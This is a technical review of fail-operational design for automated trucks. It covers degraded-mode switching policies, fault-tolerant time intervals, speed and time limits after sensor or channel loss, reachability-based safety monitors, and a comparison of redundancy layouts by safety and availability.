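Transferring control to another channel is unnecessary when the main channel can still drive safely at lower speed or with fewer manoeuvres. In that case a policy can leave it in charge and shrink its operating envelope. If $F$ is the set of faults detected so far and $S(F)$ the set of driving states the policy then permits, a sensible policy has the property

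$$F \subseteq F' \;\Rightarrow\; S(F') \subseteq S(F)$$

which means that detecting an additional fault never gives the truck more freedom. The main channel may do anything within $S(F)$, and the supervisor intervenes when the truck is about to leave it.

Mohan proposed this form of policy. Mohan and two Scania engineers, Per Roos and Johan Svahn, filed the two patent applications in Sweden in 2017 (numbers 1751581-8 and 1751580-0), both titled *System and Method for Controlling a Motor Vehicle to Drive Autonomously*. Mohan's thesis only outlines the solutions, and it is unclear whether the patents were granted. In ARCHER's final report, Svahn lists both applications as filed but also writes that the project applied for two patents and obtained them.

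Mohan's policies respond to predicted failures as well as detected ones. If a radar still works but its temperature has been rising for ten minutes, a policy based on modes alone would probably leave the vehicle in Nominal. With an envelope, engineers can write an entry that forbids overtaking as soon as the temperature passes some level, and little is lost if the radar then recovers.

Such limits can also rule out manoeuvres. For example, if no working sensor covers the neighbouring lane, the policy can forbid lane changes without changing the truck's speed.

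Supervisors can check either where the vehicle is or where it plans to go. AD-EYE's permissive envelope doesn't restrict Channel 1 until Channel 2a detects a breach. The thesis *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* proposes checking the path planner's trajectory against a safe driving envelope. This lets the supervisor reject a bad trajectory before the truck follows it. But it doesn't catch a truck that leaves its planned path because of a steering fault, so a complete policy also checks the vehicle's position.

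In the AD-EYE case study, Mohan and Törngren resolve conflicts with a fixed rule that lets the safety channel override the nominal channel at any time. The safety channel independently determines whether the vehicle's behaviour could become unsafe. If so, it simultaneously disconnects the nominal channel and starts a safe stop. The simulator gave the safety channel ground truth, the exact state of the simulated world, so the study tested the rule under ideal conditions. A real supervisor would sometimes apply it to wrong information. The AD-EYE project took the structure of its safety channel from Törngren and colleagues' supervisor.

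An envelope can also prepare the truck for a fault that hasn't happened. *Vehicle Safe Stop* (Jonasson and Broström, 2018) summarises a Volvo Cars patent application for a vehicle that may have to stop blindly after losing its environment sensors. The system calculates the highest speed at which the vehicle would not stray too far from its intended path during such a stop. This limit has to apply while the sensors still work, because the vehicle can't slow down instantly when they fail. It would make a last resort such as Emergency Stop safer on a winding road, but the truck would have to drive more slowly there every day to guard against a rare fault.

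An envelope works only while the main channel stays within it. A truck that has lost its front radar can keep driving in the right-hand lane, but a main computer with corrupted memory may not apply the new limits. Practical policies therefore need both an envelope for each mode in which the main channel drives and a transfer of control for when that channel becomes unreliable.

### When the supervisor may take over

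Törngren and colleagues distinguish internal conditions for a takeover, which concern the status of the ADS, from external conditions, which concern the traffic scene. For example, a failed self-test in the main computer is an internal condition, while getting too close to the car ahead is an external one, whatever the cause.

Internal and external conditions each cover cases that the other misses. If the truck loses one of its two braking circuits on an empty motorway, the traffic scene is no more dangerous than before, so a supervisor that checks only external conditions would let the truck continue until it needed the lost circuit. If all the truck's parts work but its planner misjudges a merging car, the internal conditions show no fault, and only the shrinking gap indicates the danger.

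They also differ in how a supervisor evaluates them. An internal condition is usually a discrete message from a monitor, which fits easily into a transition table. An external condition requires an estimate of how the scene will develop and a threshold, such as the $R_{max}$ introduced earlier. The threshold has to leave enough time for the takeover manoeuvre, but if it is too cautious, it would interrupt ordinary driving, for example whenever a car cuts in and soon pulls away. Kodiak's rule uses internal conditions, and so do most of Fu and colleagues' transitions, though their ODD check depends on the surroundings.

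Engineers can write rules in which an internal fault changes the threshold for external conditions. While the radar works, the supervisor might let the truck come within two seconds of the vehicle ahead before taking over. If the radar fails, the supervisor might take over at three seconds, because the estimate of the gap is less accurate.

To judge whether the switching conditions are well chosen, engineers need to know the correct decision in each case. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats the doer/checker/fallback decision as a classification problem. The checker can approve the nominal commands, reject them or switch to the fallback. Intervening is correct only if continuing with the nominal commands would violate a safety condition engineers specified beforehand. Each decision is a correct takeover, a correct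 approval, a needless takeover or a missed takeover.

A takeover changes what happens next, so if the truck brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. The same paper describes earlier work that addressed this by recording simulated runs of the controller and then replaying them with the monitor enabled, so that the recording shows what would have happened without it. Road data are harder to use because an automatic takeover leaves no record of what would have happened otherwise. In a large US field trial of warnings sent between connected vehicles, analysts used synchronised video and vehicle data to separate valid alerts from false and missed ones. A warning leaves the driver in control, so the analysts could at least see what the driver did next.

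### Deciding in advance or while driving

Designers have to decide how much of a policy to fix at design time, because a single speed limit cannot suit all conditions. After a radar failure, for example, the policy limits the truck to 60 km/h in the right-hand lane. This is probably slower than necessary on a dry, empty road. In dense traffic and heavy spray it may be too fast, because the truck now depends on its cameras, which detect less in those conditions.

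An advantage of fixed rules is that engineers can review each entry, simulate it in thousands of scenes and, if the table of rules is small enough, prove properties of the table mathematically, as Fu and colleagues did. The supervisor that applies the rules can be simple. Fixed rules also work the same way each time, so other drivers, remote operators and accident investigators know what to expect. Fixed rules are most valuable just after a fault, when run-time estimates are least reliable.

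However, a rule can only reflect situations its writers thought of. In *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren set quantitative safety requirements for the whole vehicle and have it adapt its decisions to the situation it perceives as it drives. Engineers then need not list every hazardous event in advance, but they must show that the vehicle estimates its situation accurately enough to meet those requirements, which is much harder than reviewing a table.

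ARCHER's researchers recognized both problems. Svahn writes that the project's safety work focused on how to handle risk during autonomous operation and what counts as safe enough in given circumstances, and that no existing method addressed these questions. Mohan proposed policies fixed at design time but listed a better division between design-time and run-time decisions as future work.

Current designs mix the two. Kodiak fixes the trigger and the response in advance but plans the fallback path while driving. Fu and colleagues fix the transitions and expect the path planner to apply Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for keeping safe distances and giving way. RSS uses the current positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, but it assumes that the ADS never malfunctions and that perception is perfect. The fixed policy covers cases where those assumptions fail.

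The most defensible approach is for engineers to settle in advance any decision that doesn't depend on traffic, such as which computer may control the brakes after a given failure. The truck has to decide when to begin a lane change and which gap to use while driving, because those choices depend on the cars around it. For speed, the truck can combine both approaches by always using the lower of a fixed limit and a limit calculated from the current scene. An over-optimistic calculation then can't push the truck above the fixed limit, although in bad weather the truck still relies on the calculation to slow it down further.

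### Where switching rules go wrong

Partial failures often leave gaps between rules. A policy may cover a working radar and a failed one, but not a radar that delivers every other frame. Numerical conditions can also leave gaps. If one rule stops the truck when visibility falls below 50 m and another lets it continue above 60 m, the truck has no instruction at 55 m. The usual remedy is a default entry that covers everything else, such as the stored stop in triple modular redundancy. A default should be the safest response available, but a stored stop may be a poor one in the left lane, so engineers need to limit how many events reach it.

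Having two components control the vehicle at once can be more dangerous than having none. If the main computer steers left around an obstacle while the safety controller steers right, the truck may hit it. Fu and colleagues require that exactly one component control the vehicle at any time, and that it be healthy. They rely on disconnecting the old controller before the new one acts. In the example with three faults, shutting off the virtual machine stops the driving software but leaves the main computer running, so its monitor can still trigger an Emergency Stop. In Safe Stop the monitor may be faulty, so the safety controller first cuts power to the whole computer.

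This rule is harder to apply when the primary network fails. The main computer's monitor and the safety controller send each other queries over that network, so each stops receiving answers and could register the other as failed. The main computer would then select Detour, and the safety controller would select Safe Stop. The design resolves this conflict because the safety controller also monitors the network and can cut the main computer's power, while the main computer has lost its route to the actuators. If both could reach the brakes and neither could disconnect the other, the design would need another way to resolve the conflict.

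Fu and colleagues assume that all transitions happen instantly and never fail. In a real truck, cutting the power and starting the other controller takes time. If the change took 0.2 seconds, a truck at 80 km/h would travel 4.4 m, and its brakes and steering would need a defined behaviour for that interval, such as holding the last safe command.

A vehicle flickers between modes when a condition hovers around the threshold for switching. Suppose a truck slows down when camera range falls below 100 m and speeds up again above 100 m. In patchy fog it would brake and accelerate repeatedly, which would confuse the drivers behind it and wear its brakes. Engineers can prevent this by using separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode, such as slowing down below 100 m and speeding up only above 150 m, or by requiring a minimum time in each mode.

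*The Safety Shell* separates its thresholds in a similar way. The arbitrator calculates a safety indicator $\zeta_j$ for the channel $j$ that is currently driving. One threshold marks sufficient safety, and a lower one marks immediate danger. If the arbitrator's earlier rules do not settle the choice of channel, it applies

$$C = \begin{cases} T_{escape} & \text{if } \zeta_j \leq \zeta_{unsafe} \\ j & \text{if } \zeta_j > \zeta_{unsafe} \end{cases}$$

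where $C$ is its choice and $T_{escape}$ is the fallback planner's escape path. A channel that has dropped a little below sufficient safety can therefore keep driving, and the vehicle does not abandon its trip because of a small fluctuation. The price is that the vehicle sometimes continues with a channel that the arbitrator no longer considers sufficiently safe.

Fu and colleagues avoid flickering because their policy has no transition back to a better mode. They also treat every fault as permanent, so a vehicle that followed their table exactly would end its trip after any confirmed fault, even one that disappeared a second later. How much this matters depends on how well the monitors filter out brief disturbances.

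Any policy that permits recovery risks returning the vehicle to normal too early. Törngren and colleagues left handing back control to future work. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of recovery, because the degraded mode may hide the fault. For example, a loose sensor might vibrate only above 70 km/h. When the truck slows to 60 km/h, the vibration stops and the monitor clears the fault, so the truck speeds up until the sensor vibrates again. A rule that waits for ten fault-free minutes would not break this cycle, but one that counts how often the fault has recurred would. The policy also has to ensure that the returning channel has an up-to-date plan, or its first command may jerk the steering wheel.

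When a policy sets an operating envelope for each fault, a vehicle with several unrelated faults can obey all the matching entries together. If a radar failure limits a truck to 60 km/h and a weak brake limits it to 50 km/h, the truck stays below 50 km/h. This does not work for parts that back each other up. A policy may allow 60 km/h without radar because the camera can measure distances, and 60 km/h without the camera because the radar can. If both fail, the two entries still permit 60 km/h, although neither sensor can measure distances. Engineers therefore need separate entries for such combinations, which they can find by checking pairs of faults for parts that replace each other. Ten faults make 45 pairs, so checking them is far less work than writing an entry for every possible combination.

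Sometimes the rules conflict. If a vehicle's battery catches fire in a tunnel while a brake is failing, one rule requires it to drive out and another requires it to stop soon. No speed satisfies both, so the policy needs an order of priority that someone has justified in advance.

Fu and colleagues model only combinations of faults for which a degraded mode is always available. If the safety controller fails, the truck enters Detour and depends on the main computer, which sends its Emergency Stop command over the primary network. If that network then fails too, the main computer can't reach the brakes, and the safety controller, the only part that can send commands over the secondary network, has already failed. The policy has no mode for this pair of faults. It also doesn't cover faults that occur after the vehicle enters Safe Stop or Emergency Stop, because Fu and colleagues assume that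 the vehicle is safe immediately. But a truck braking from 80 km/h at 4 m/s² needs 5.6 seconds and 62 m to stop.

Adding modes would not help with the pair, because every mode needs a part that can carry it out. The stored hydraulic pressure in Duerr and colleagues' design could stop the truck without a command, provided the watchdog also responds when the computers lose their connection to the brakes.

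## Setting speed and time limits for each degraded mode

For each degraded mode, designers have to determine how quickly the vehicle must enter the mode after a fault, how fast it may then drive, and how long it may continue before it stops.

### The time between a fault and the danger

ISO 26262 calls the time available for responding to a fault the fault-tolerant time interval. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), the standard defines it as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the interval to other kinds of systems, measures it assuming that no protective mechanism acts. A faster monitor therefore uses up less of the interval but doesn't lengthen it.

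Suppose a truck 2.5 m wide is in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, with 0.5 m to spare on each side, when a fault makes it drift sideways at 1 m/s. At 80 km/h, a heading only 2.6° off the direction of the lane is enough to cause this. The truck crosses the line after 0.5 s, and the whole response has to fit into that time. An illustrative division is:

| Share | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor confirms the fault after three bad frames, at 20 frames per second | 0.15 s |
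| Decision | The policy gives the new mode | 0.05 s |
| Switching | The selector disconnects the faulty channel and connects the fallback | 0.10 s |
| Response | The wheels turn and the truck stops drifting | 0.20 s |

To stop a drift of 1 m/s in the last 0.2 s, the fallback would have to push the truck back at 5 m/s², which is enough to roll many loaded trucks over. The designers would have to shorten the other shares or prevent such a drift from building up.

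A less strict calculation asks only whether the truck stays in its lane. *VLM-CASE* (2026) assumes that the drift continues unchanged during the response time and then slows at a rate limited by the tyres' grip. The total drift is

$$d = v_{out}\,\rho + \frac{v_{out}^2}{2a_y}, \qquad a_y = \sqrt{(\mu g)^2 - a_x^2}$$

where $v_{out}$ is the sideways speed, $\rho$ is the response time before the truck starts to correct, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient of the road, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $a_x$ is the braking rate and $a_y$ is the sideways deceleration that remains available. In the example, detection, decision and switching take 0.3 s and use 0.3 m. The truck can stop drifting in the other 0.2 m if it manages 2.5 m/s² sideways.

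The formula also shows that braking can make the drift worse, because braking and steering share the same grip. On a slippery road with $\mu = 0.3$, a truck that doesn't brake can stop the drift within 0.17 m. If it brakes at 2.8 m/s², it needs 0.55 m, which is more than the 0.5 m available, so it leaves the lane even if the fallback reacts instantly. On slippery roads, the fallback should therefore straighten the truck before braking hard. The 0.5 m is also slightly optimistic, since a turned vehicle takes up more width. A 6 m tractor unit pointing 2.6° off the lane reaches about 13 cm further to the side.

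Engineers often disagree about how long the interval is. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that they can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to say when the hazardous event begins. In the example, it could begin when a wheel touches the line or when the truck comes close to a car in the next lane. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide up the interval but gives very little guidance on how.

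For BMW's two-channel system, *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* allows 200 ms to activate a working fallback after a failure. Waiting for three frames, as in the table, would use 150 ms of that. The system also has 200 ms to start slowing down after the switch. Slowing down reduces the risk, so the requirement to stay on the planned path drops from ASIL D in normal driving to ASIL B on the fallback.

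Engineers can save time at several points. *Maxwait* (2026) uses a timer, much like a watchdog, to detect a missing message within a fixed time, even if the whole network has failed, provided that the local computer still works. Spreading a function over many computers adds delays, according to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), but putting it on one central computer creates a single point of failure. Older parts may also have switching times chosen to suit a human driver. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* recommends reviewing these times, because switching may be faster when there is no driver to startle, or slower if the software controls the truck well enough.

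Driving more slowly leaves more time for the next fault. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) derives how far a constant steering error carries a vehicle sideways. For small angles, the offset after time $T$ is

$$y = \frac{v^2\,\Delta\delta}{2L}\,T^2$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\Delta\delta$ is the steering error in radians and $L$ is the wheelbase. With a wheelbase of 4 m and an error of half a degree, the truck uses up its 0.5 m in 0.96 s at 80 km/h and in 1.28 s at 60 km/h. A lower speed limit can therefore help after a steering or computer fault, even when the sensors still work perfectly.

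### How fast the vehicle may drive with reduced sensing

A vehicle that has lost a sensor must still be able to stop within the distance its remaining sensors cover. This requires

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m \leq R$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ is the time before the brakes take effect, $a$ is the braking rate, $m$ is a safety margin and $R$ is the range of the remaining sensors. The vehicle covers $vt$ at full speed before it starts to slow down, then needs $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

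$$v_{max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2a(R - m)}$$

Suppose the truck's cameras cover 80 m, the brakes take effect after 0.5 s and the margin is 5 m. If the truck can brake at 4 m/s², it may drive at up to about 81 km/h. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 2 m/s², the limit is about 59 km/h.

| Sensor range | Limit at 4 m/s² | Limit at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 61 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 80 m | 81 km/h | 59 km/h |
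| 120 m | 102 km/h | 74 km/h |

Braking matters much more than reaction time here. Doubling $t$ to one second lowers the 81 km/h limit only to 75 km/h.

Each value must describe the vehicle after the fault. $R$ is the distance at which the remaining sensors reliably detect the smallest object that matters in the current light and weather, which is usually shorter than the manufacturer's maximum range. $t$ includes the delay of a slower backup channel if one is driving. $a$ must allow for lost braking capacity and should be a rate that following drivers can cope with. Lodder and colleagues cap braking at 3.5 m/s², following a standard for adaptive cruise control, and at that rate the truck's limit would be 76 km/h. $m$ covers errors in the measured distance and leaves a gap in front of the stopped truck.

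The formula describes a stationary obstacle on a flat, straight road, so it leaves out several dangers:

- An oncoming vehicle uses up part of the range. If a car approaches at the truck's speed and both brake at 4 m/s² after half a second, the limit falls from 81 to about 56 km/h. If the car doesn't brake, even that is too fast.
- A pedestrian or a car can enter the lane well inside the sensor range. The truck then has less than $R$ to stop in, however far its cameras reach.
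- Gravity reduces braking on a downhill road. On a 5% slope, the slippery-road limit drops from 59 to about 52 km/h.
- A slow truck can be a hazard to faster traffic behind it, and nothing in the formula discourages a very low speed.

The formula is also too cautious in ordinary traffic, where the vehicle ahead is moving and needs some distance to stop as well.

The speed limit can come from the planner instead of a separate rule. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes methods that place imaginary obstacles in areas the sensors no longer cover. If the planner always keeps enough distance to stop for obstacles, an imaginary stationary car at the edge of the sensor range limits the truck's speed. On a bend or near the top of a hill, where the cameras cover less road, the imaginary car moves closer and the truck slows down. The supervisor still needs a fixed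 limit in case the planner has a fault.

Regulators have also tied a speed limit to what the fallback can do. According to Bazilinskyy, UN Regulation 157 allows its higher limit of 130 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### How long the vehicle may drive without a backup

A truck that has lost only its fallback channel doesn't have to slow down for its sensors, but its remaining channel might fail too. If that channel fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of a failure within the time $T$ is

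$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T} \approx \lambda T$$

Drago and colleagues assume that a complex channel fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour. At that rate, the chance of a failure is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ during a three-minute drive to a safe stopping place and $4 \times 10^{-5}$, or 80 times as high, during a four-hour drive to the destination. A designer who accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure after each lost backup would allow six minutes of driving.

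These figures apply once the first channel has failed, so we have to multiply them by the rate of first failures to compare them with the ASIL D target of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. If that rate is also $10^{-5}$ per hour, a policy that lets the truck drive on for four hours leads to $4 \times 10^{-10}$ double failures per hour. This is 25 times lower than the target, which seems to show that the truck could finish its trip.

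The calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent. They may share a cause, or one may lead to the other, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) calls a cascading failure.

Some shared causes take time to reach the second channel, such as coolant that leaks onto one computer and later onto another. Suppose that one in every hundred first failures has such a cause, which disables the remaining channel after an hour on average. These figures are invented, but they change the result completely.

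| Time without a backup | Chance of a second failure, independent | Chance with the slow shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1 hour | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 4 hours | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-2}$ |

With the shared cause included, four hours of driving in degraded mode gives about $10^{-7}$ double failures per hour, ten times the ASIL D target. Three minutes gives $5 \times 10^{-9}$, which meets the target. Linked failures, even rare ones, are therefore the main reason to keep the time limit short.

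A time limit doesn't help when a shared cause disables both channels at once. In Drago and colleagues' baseline, 12.5% of the failures of complex parts have a common cause, and they also try 5% and 20%. At $10^{-5}$ failures per hour, 12.5% gives $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, about 3,000 times the rate at which both channels would fail independently during a four-hour drive.

The model in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* also suggests that time limits have a small effect on total risk. It allows one hour of driving in a degraded state. In the designs that have such a state, the chance of a failure during that hour is between about $6 \times 10^{-9}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$ over 10,000 hours of operation. The chance of failing without first entering a degraded state is about $10^{-2}$, partly because the model requires every actuator to work. The failure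 rates are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out causes that spread slowly from one computer to another, so it can't settle how long a real truck should keep driving. But it suggests that engineers will gain more from better monitors and a second set of actuators than from cutting the time limit from an hour to ten minutes.

A sensible policy would set different limits for different faults. If a self-test shows that one sensor in the backup channel has failed and nothing else has changed, a longer drive is easy to justify. If the backup has lost power for an unknown reason, or its temperature was rising before it failed, the truck should stop within minutes. The limit also has to account for the distance between refuges, since the truck travels only 3 km in three minutes at 60 km/h.

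### Safe states and the way to a stop

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* combines these requirements in a formal definition. Let $x_k$ be the vehicle's state at time step $k$, including its position, speed and heading. After a particular fault, a fail-safe policy must satisfy

$$\exists K < \infty: \quad x_k \in X_{safe} \text{ for } 0 \leq k \leq K, \quad x_k \in X_{MRC} \text{ for all } k \geq K$$

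Here $X_{safe}$ is the set of states that are safe with that fault, and $X_{MRC}$ is the smaller set of minimal risk conditions. The vehicle must stay safe at every step, reach a minimal risk condition after a finite number of steps and remain in one. A manoeuvre that ends safely on the shoulder doesn't meet these requirements if the truck cut off a car on the way.

Both sets depend on the fault. Losing the radar doesn't affect the truck's brakes, but it removes high speeds from $X_{safe}$, so the speed limit becomes one edge of the set. The definition requires $K$ to be finite but sets no upper limit, so a four-hour drive could still qualify. For a truck without a backup, the designers have to add the time limit themselves.

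A vehicle can also look safe when it is already too late to avoid a crash. A truck driving at 80 km/h, 20 m from a stationary car and with no room to swerve, has not hit anything yet, but it needs 41 m to stop even if it brakes at 6 m/s². The review calls the set of states like this the inevitable failure set. If the vehicle detects a fault only after entering it, no policy can prevent the crash. The vehicle must therefore stay far enough from this set, even when nothing seems wrong, to allow for the time it takes to notice a fault. The review adds that real faults can develop gradually, as when a sensor drifts out of calibration.

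### Checking that a safe stop is still possible

A monitor can avoid the inevitable failure set by checking, before each command takes effect, that the vehicle will still be able to reach a safe state afterwards. *A Safety Monitoring Concept for Fully Automated Driving* (Kojchev, Klintberg and Fredriksson, 2020) describes such a monitor, developed at Volvo Autonomous Solutions and Chalmers University of Technology. The monitor uses backward reachability, which works back from the states where the vehicle should end up to find the states from which it can reach them.

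The calculation uses a simplified model in which the next state is $Ax + Ew$. The matrix $A$ describes how the truck moves under a simple lane-following controller, $w$ is a disturbance and $E$ describes its effect. The disturbances must stay within a known set $W$, which can also include errors in the model and in the measured position. For a target set $X$, such as all the states in which the truck is inside its lane, the states that lead there in one step are

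$$Pre(X) = \{x : Ax + Ew \in X \text{ for all } w \in W\}$$

Repeating the calculation and keeping only the states inside the target each time gives the states from which the truck stays in its lane for $N$ steps under any disturbance in $W$. Kojchev and colleagues call this the set of permissible states.

Engineers compute the set of permissible states in advance, so the truck has little to compute while driving. At each step, the monitor predicts every state that the main driving software's command could lead to. If all of them are in the permissible set, and the monitor predicts no other road user in the area the truck needs, it passes the command on. Otherwise it starts an evasive manoeuvre that it confirmed as safe one step earlier. As long as the truck starts in a permissible state and the model holds, a safe manoeuvre is always available.

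The monitor can also adjust the permissible set while the truck is driving, which suits degraded modes. If a fault makes the truck's position less certain, the disturbances become larger and the permissible set shrinks. The method approximates the smaller set by moving the original set's edges inwards, without repeating the full calculation. Before shrinking the set, the monitor checks that the truck's predicted next state would still be inside it. If not, the evasive manoeuvre starts immediately.

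Kojchev and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulation of a 13.6 m truck and semi-trailer at 70 km/h. The 1,100 m road had lanes 3.75 m wide and a bend with a radius of 400 m, with no other traffic. They gave the truck steering commands that would take it out of its lane in the bend. The monitor detected that the predicted states had left the permissible set and braked the truck to a stop at 3.3 m/s². They repeated the test in more detailed truck simulation software but did not publish those results.

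As in Simplex, the monitor responded to the bad commands without diagnosing their cause. But the simulation doesn't show that the stop was safe. The permissible set assumes a controller that follows the lane, whereas the evasive manoeuvre sets the steering straight and brakes. The truck needs about 57 m to stop from 70 km/h. Travelling straight for that distance in a bend with a 400 m radius would put it about 4 m from its path, outside the lane. Kojchev and colleagues leave the choice of manoeuvre to future work, and suggest either stopping on the shoulder or calculating a separate permissible set for each manoeuvre.

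A separate set for each stopping manoeuvre would suit a safety policy well. The monitor could track which stops remain possible and make the truck pull over while it can still reach the shoulder. But each set would have to use the same steering and braking as the manoeuvre it is meant to guarantee, with the values that apply after the fault.

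## Weighing safety against availability and cost

Besides speed and time limits, a policy must specify whether a truck should keep driving after a fault. It can make the truck stop at the first confirmed fault, or let it continue on the parts that still work until too few remain. The choice affects safety, availability (how much of the time the truck can do its job) and how much hardware the manufacturer has to install.

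### The case for each choice

The main reason to stop early is that a second failure becomes more likely with every hour a truck drives without a backup. Stopping early also keeps the policy short.

The case for driving on after a fault starts from the danger of stopping. Spicer, Bahouth and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency and cost of crashes, fatalities, and injuries involving disabled vehicles*, used US crash records to estimate the harm that making disabled vehicles easier to see could address. Their estimate was 566 deaths and 14,371 injuries a year between 2016 and 2018, according to CollisionWeek's *Study Says Stopped-Vehicle Crashes Result in Hundreds of Fatalities Yearly* (2021). The study was commissioned by a company that makes hazard lighting and had an interest in a high figure. The totals also don't give the risk per stop, because they leave out stops in which no one was hurt.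 But they are large enough that a stopped truck can't be treated as harmless.

Some stops are also unnecessary. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car was driving itself in Fremont, California, when a diagnostic check mistook a tiny rounding error for a mismatch in the car's location. The check shut down the ADS, and less than 2.5 seconds later the car hit a street sign on the median, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), which Pony.ai filed. Nobody was hurt, and the company corrected the code in all three affected vehicles by the next day. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the crash also led to the suspension of Pony.ai's driverless testing permit. The car had been driving normally before the check intervened. But the shutdown left it coasting, so the crash is stronger evidence against switching off without a fallback than against stopping under control.

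A simple rule shows how the two kinds of mistake compare. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm and the probability that the fault is real is $p$. Let $C_m$ be the extra harm from driving on with a real fault and $C_s$ the harm from a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_s + C_m}$$

One fixed alarm threshold cannot suit every road, because the harm of a needless stop depends on where the truck is. Two invented ratios illustrate this. If driving on with a real fault is 50 times as harmful as a needless stop, the truck should stop whenever the alarm has more than about a 2% chance of being right. In the left lane of a busy motorway, a needless stop might be half as harmful as driving on with a real fault. The truck should then stop only if that chance is above one in three, and otherwise slow down or move to a better lane while the monitor gathers more evidence.

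*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores safety gain and availability cost separately. Safety gain measures how much a monitor improves safety, and availability cost measures how much performance the system loses because of it. A missed error lowers safety gain, and a needless intervention raises availability cost. Separate scores keep a monitor that constantly stops the vehicle from being rated well on safety alone.

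False alarms can also lead people to disable the protection. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which automatically steers an aircraft away from the ground. During its development, one pilot indicated that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. A fleet operator whose driverless trucks lose deliveries to false alarms has a similar motive to ask for looser thresholds.

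### Four layouts for a motorway pilot

The benefit of stopping or continuing also depends on what a layout's remaining channels can do. Manufacturers' designs are usually proprietary and hard to compare, according to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*. Drago and colleagues therefore compared the four generic layouts introduced earlier, all as level 4 motorway pilots: triple modular redundancy (three channels and a vote), doer/checker/fallback by channel, doer/checker/fallback by layer, and AD-EYE.

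They modelled each layout as a stochastic activity network, a diagram in which tokens represent working parts and random events remove them. The layered design, for example, starts with one token for each of its four complex parts and two for its selectors. When a complex part fails, a further random draw decides whether it falls silent or becomes erratic. The network then checks whether the truck can keep driving, must stop, or has lost control. Every truck eventually ends in a safe state, meaning a controlled stop, or an unsafe one. Drago and colleagues calculated the probabilities numerically from these rules:

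$$S(t) = 1 - P_{unsafe}(t), \qquad R(t) = 1 - P_{unsafe}(t) - P_{safe}(t)$$

Safety, $S(t)$, is the chance that the truck has not reached the unsafe state by time $t$. Reliability, $R(t)$, is the chance that it is still in service. A truck that has stopped safely on the shoulder therefore counts towards $S$ but not towards $R$.

| Assumption | Baseline | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of a complex part, such as a channel or monitor | $10^{-5}$ per hour | None |
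| Failures of a voter or selector | $10^{-6}$ per hour | None |
| Share of complex failures that are erratic | 30% | 10% and 50% |
| Chance that the stored stop succeeds | 85% | 75% and 95% |
| Disagreements among healthy voting channels | $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$ per hour | None |

The stored stop is the last resort in all four layouts. Drago and colleagues evaluated the layouts after 5,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 35,000 hours of operation, and as operating time approaches infinity. At 80 km/h, 35,000 hours is 2.8 million km. The ranks below run from 1 (best) to 6.

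| Layout | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Reliability | Chance of eventually ending in a safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doer/checker/fallback by layer | 1 | 3 | Close to voting with low disagreement |
| Doer/checker/fallback by channel | 3, later 2 | 5 | 2 |
| AD-EYE | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting, low disagreement | 2, later 3 | 1 or 2 | Below voting with high disagreement |
| Voting, medium disagreement | 5 | 1 or 2 | Below voting with high disagreement |
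| Voting, high disagreement | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Voting with low or medium disagreement also had the longest mean time to failure, which is the average time until the truck stops for good, safely or not.

### Why the rankings differ

The layered design is safest over these horizons because no single failure of a complex part forces the vehicle to use the stored stop. If one layer fails silently, the other can still drive. A dangerous outcome usually requires a second failure or a gate that approves a bad path.

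In the layout by channel, a single silent failure of the monitor triggers the stored stop. With the baseline values, the monitor fails independently of the other parts at $0.875 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour, 70% of those failures are silent, and the stored stop fails 15% of the time. Multiplying the three gives about $9 \times 10^{-7}$ unsafe endings per hour from this route alone, about 90 times the ASIL D target. The inputs are assumptions, so the absolute figure means little, but the calculation shows how much a layout that stops at the first fault depends on the quality of its stop.

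The voting design stays in service longest because it can keep driving after losing two of its three channels, although nothing then checks the last one. Healthy channels can also disagree. At the high rate, this happens about once every 10,000 hours, ten times as often as any one channel fails, and each time the truck has to rely on the stored stop. At that rate, voting is both the least safe and the least reliable of the six designs, even though it has the most complete redundancy.

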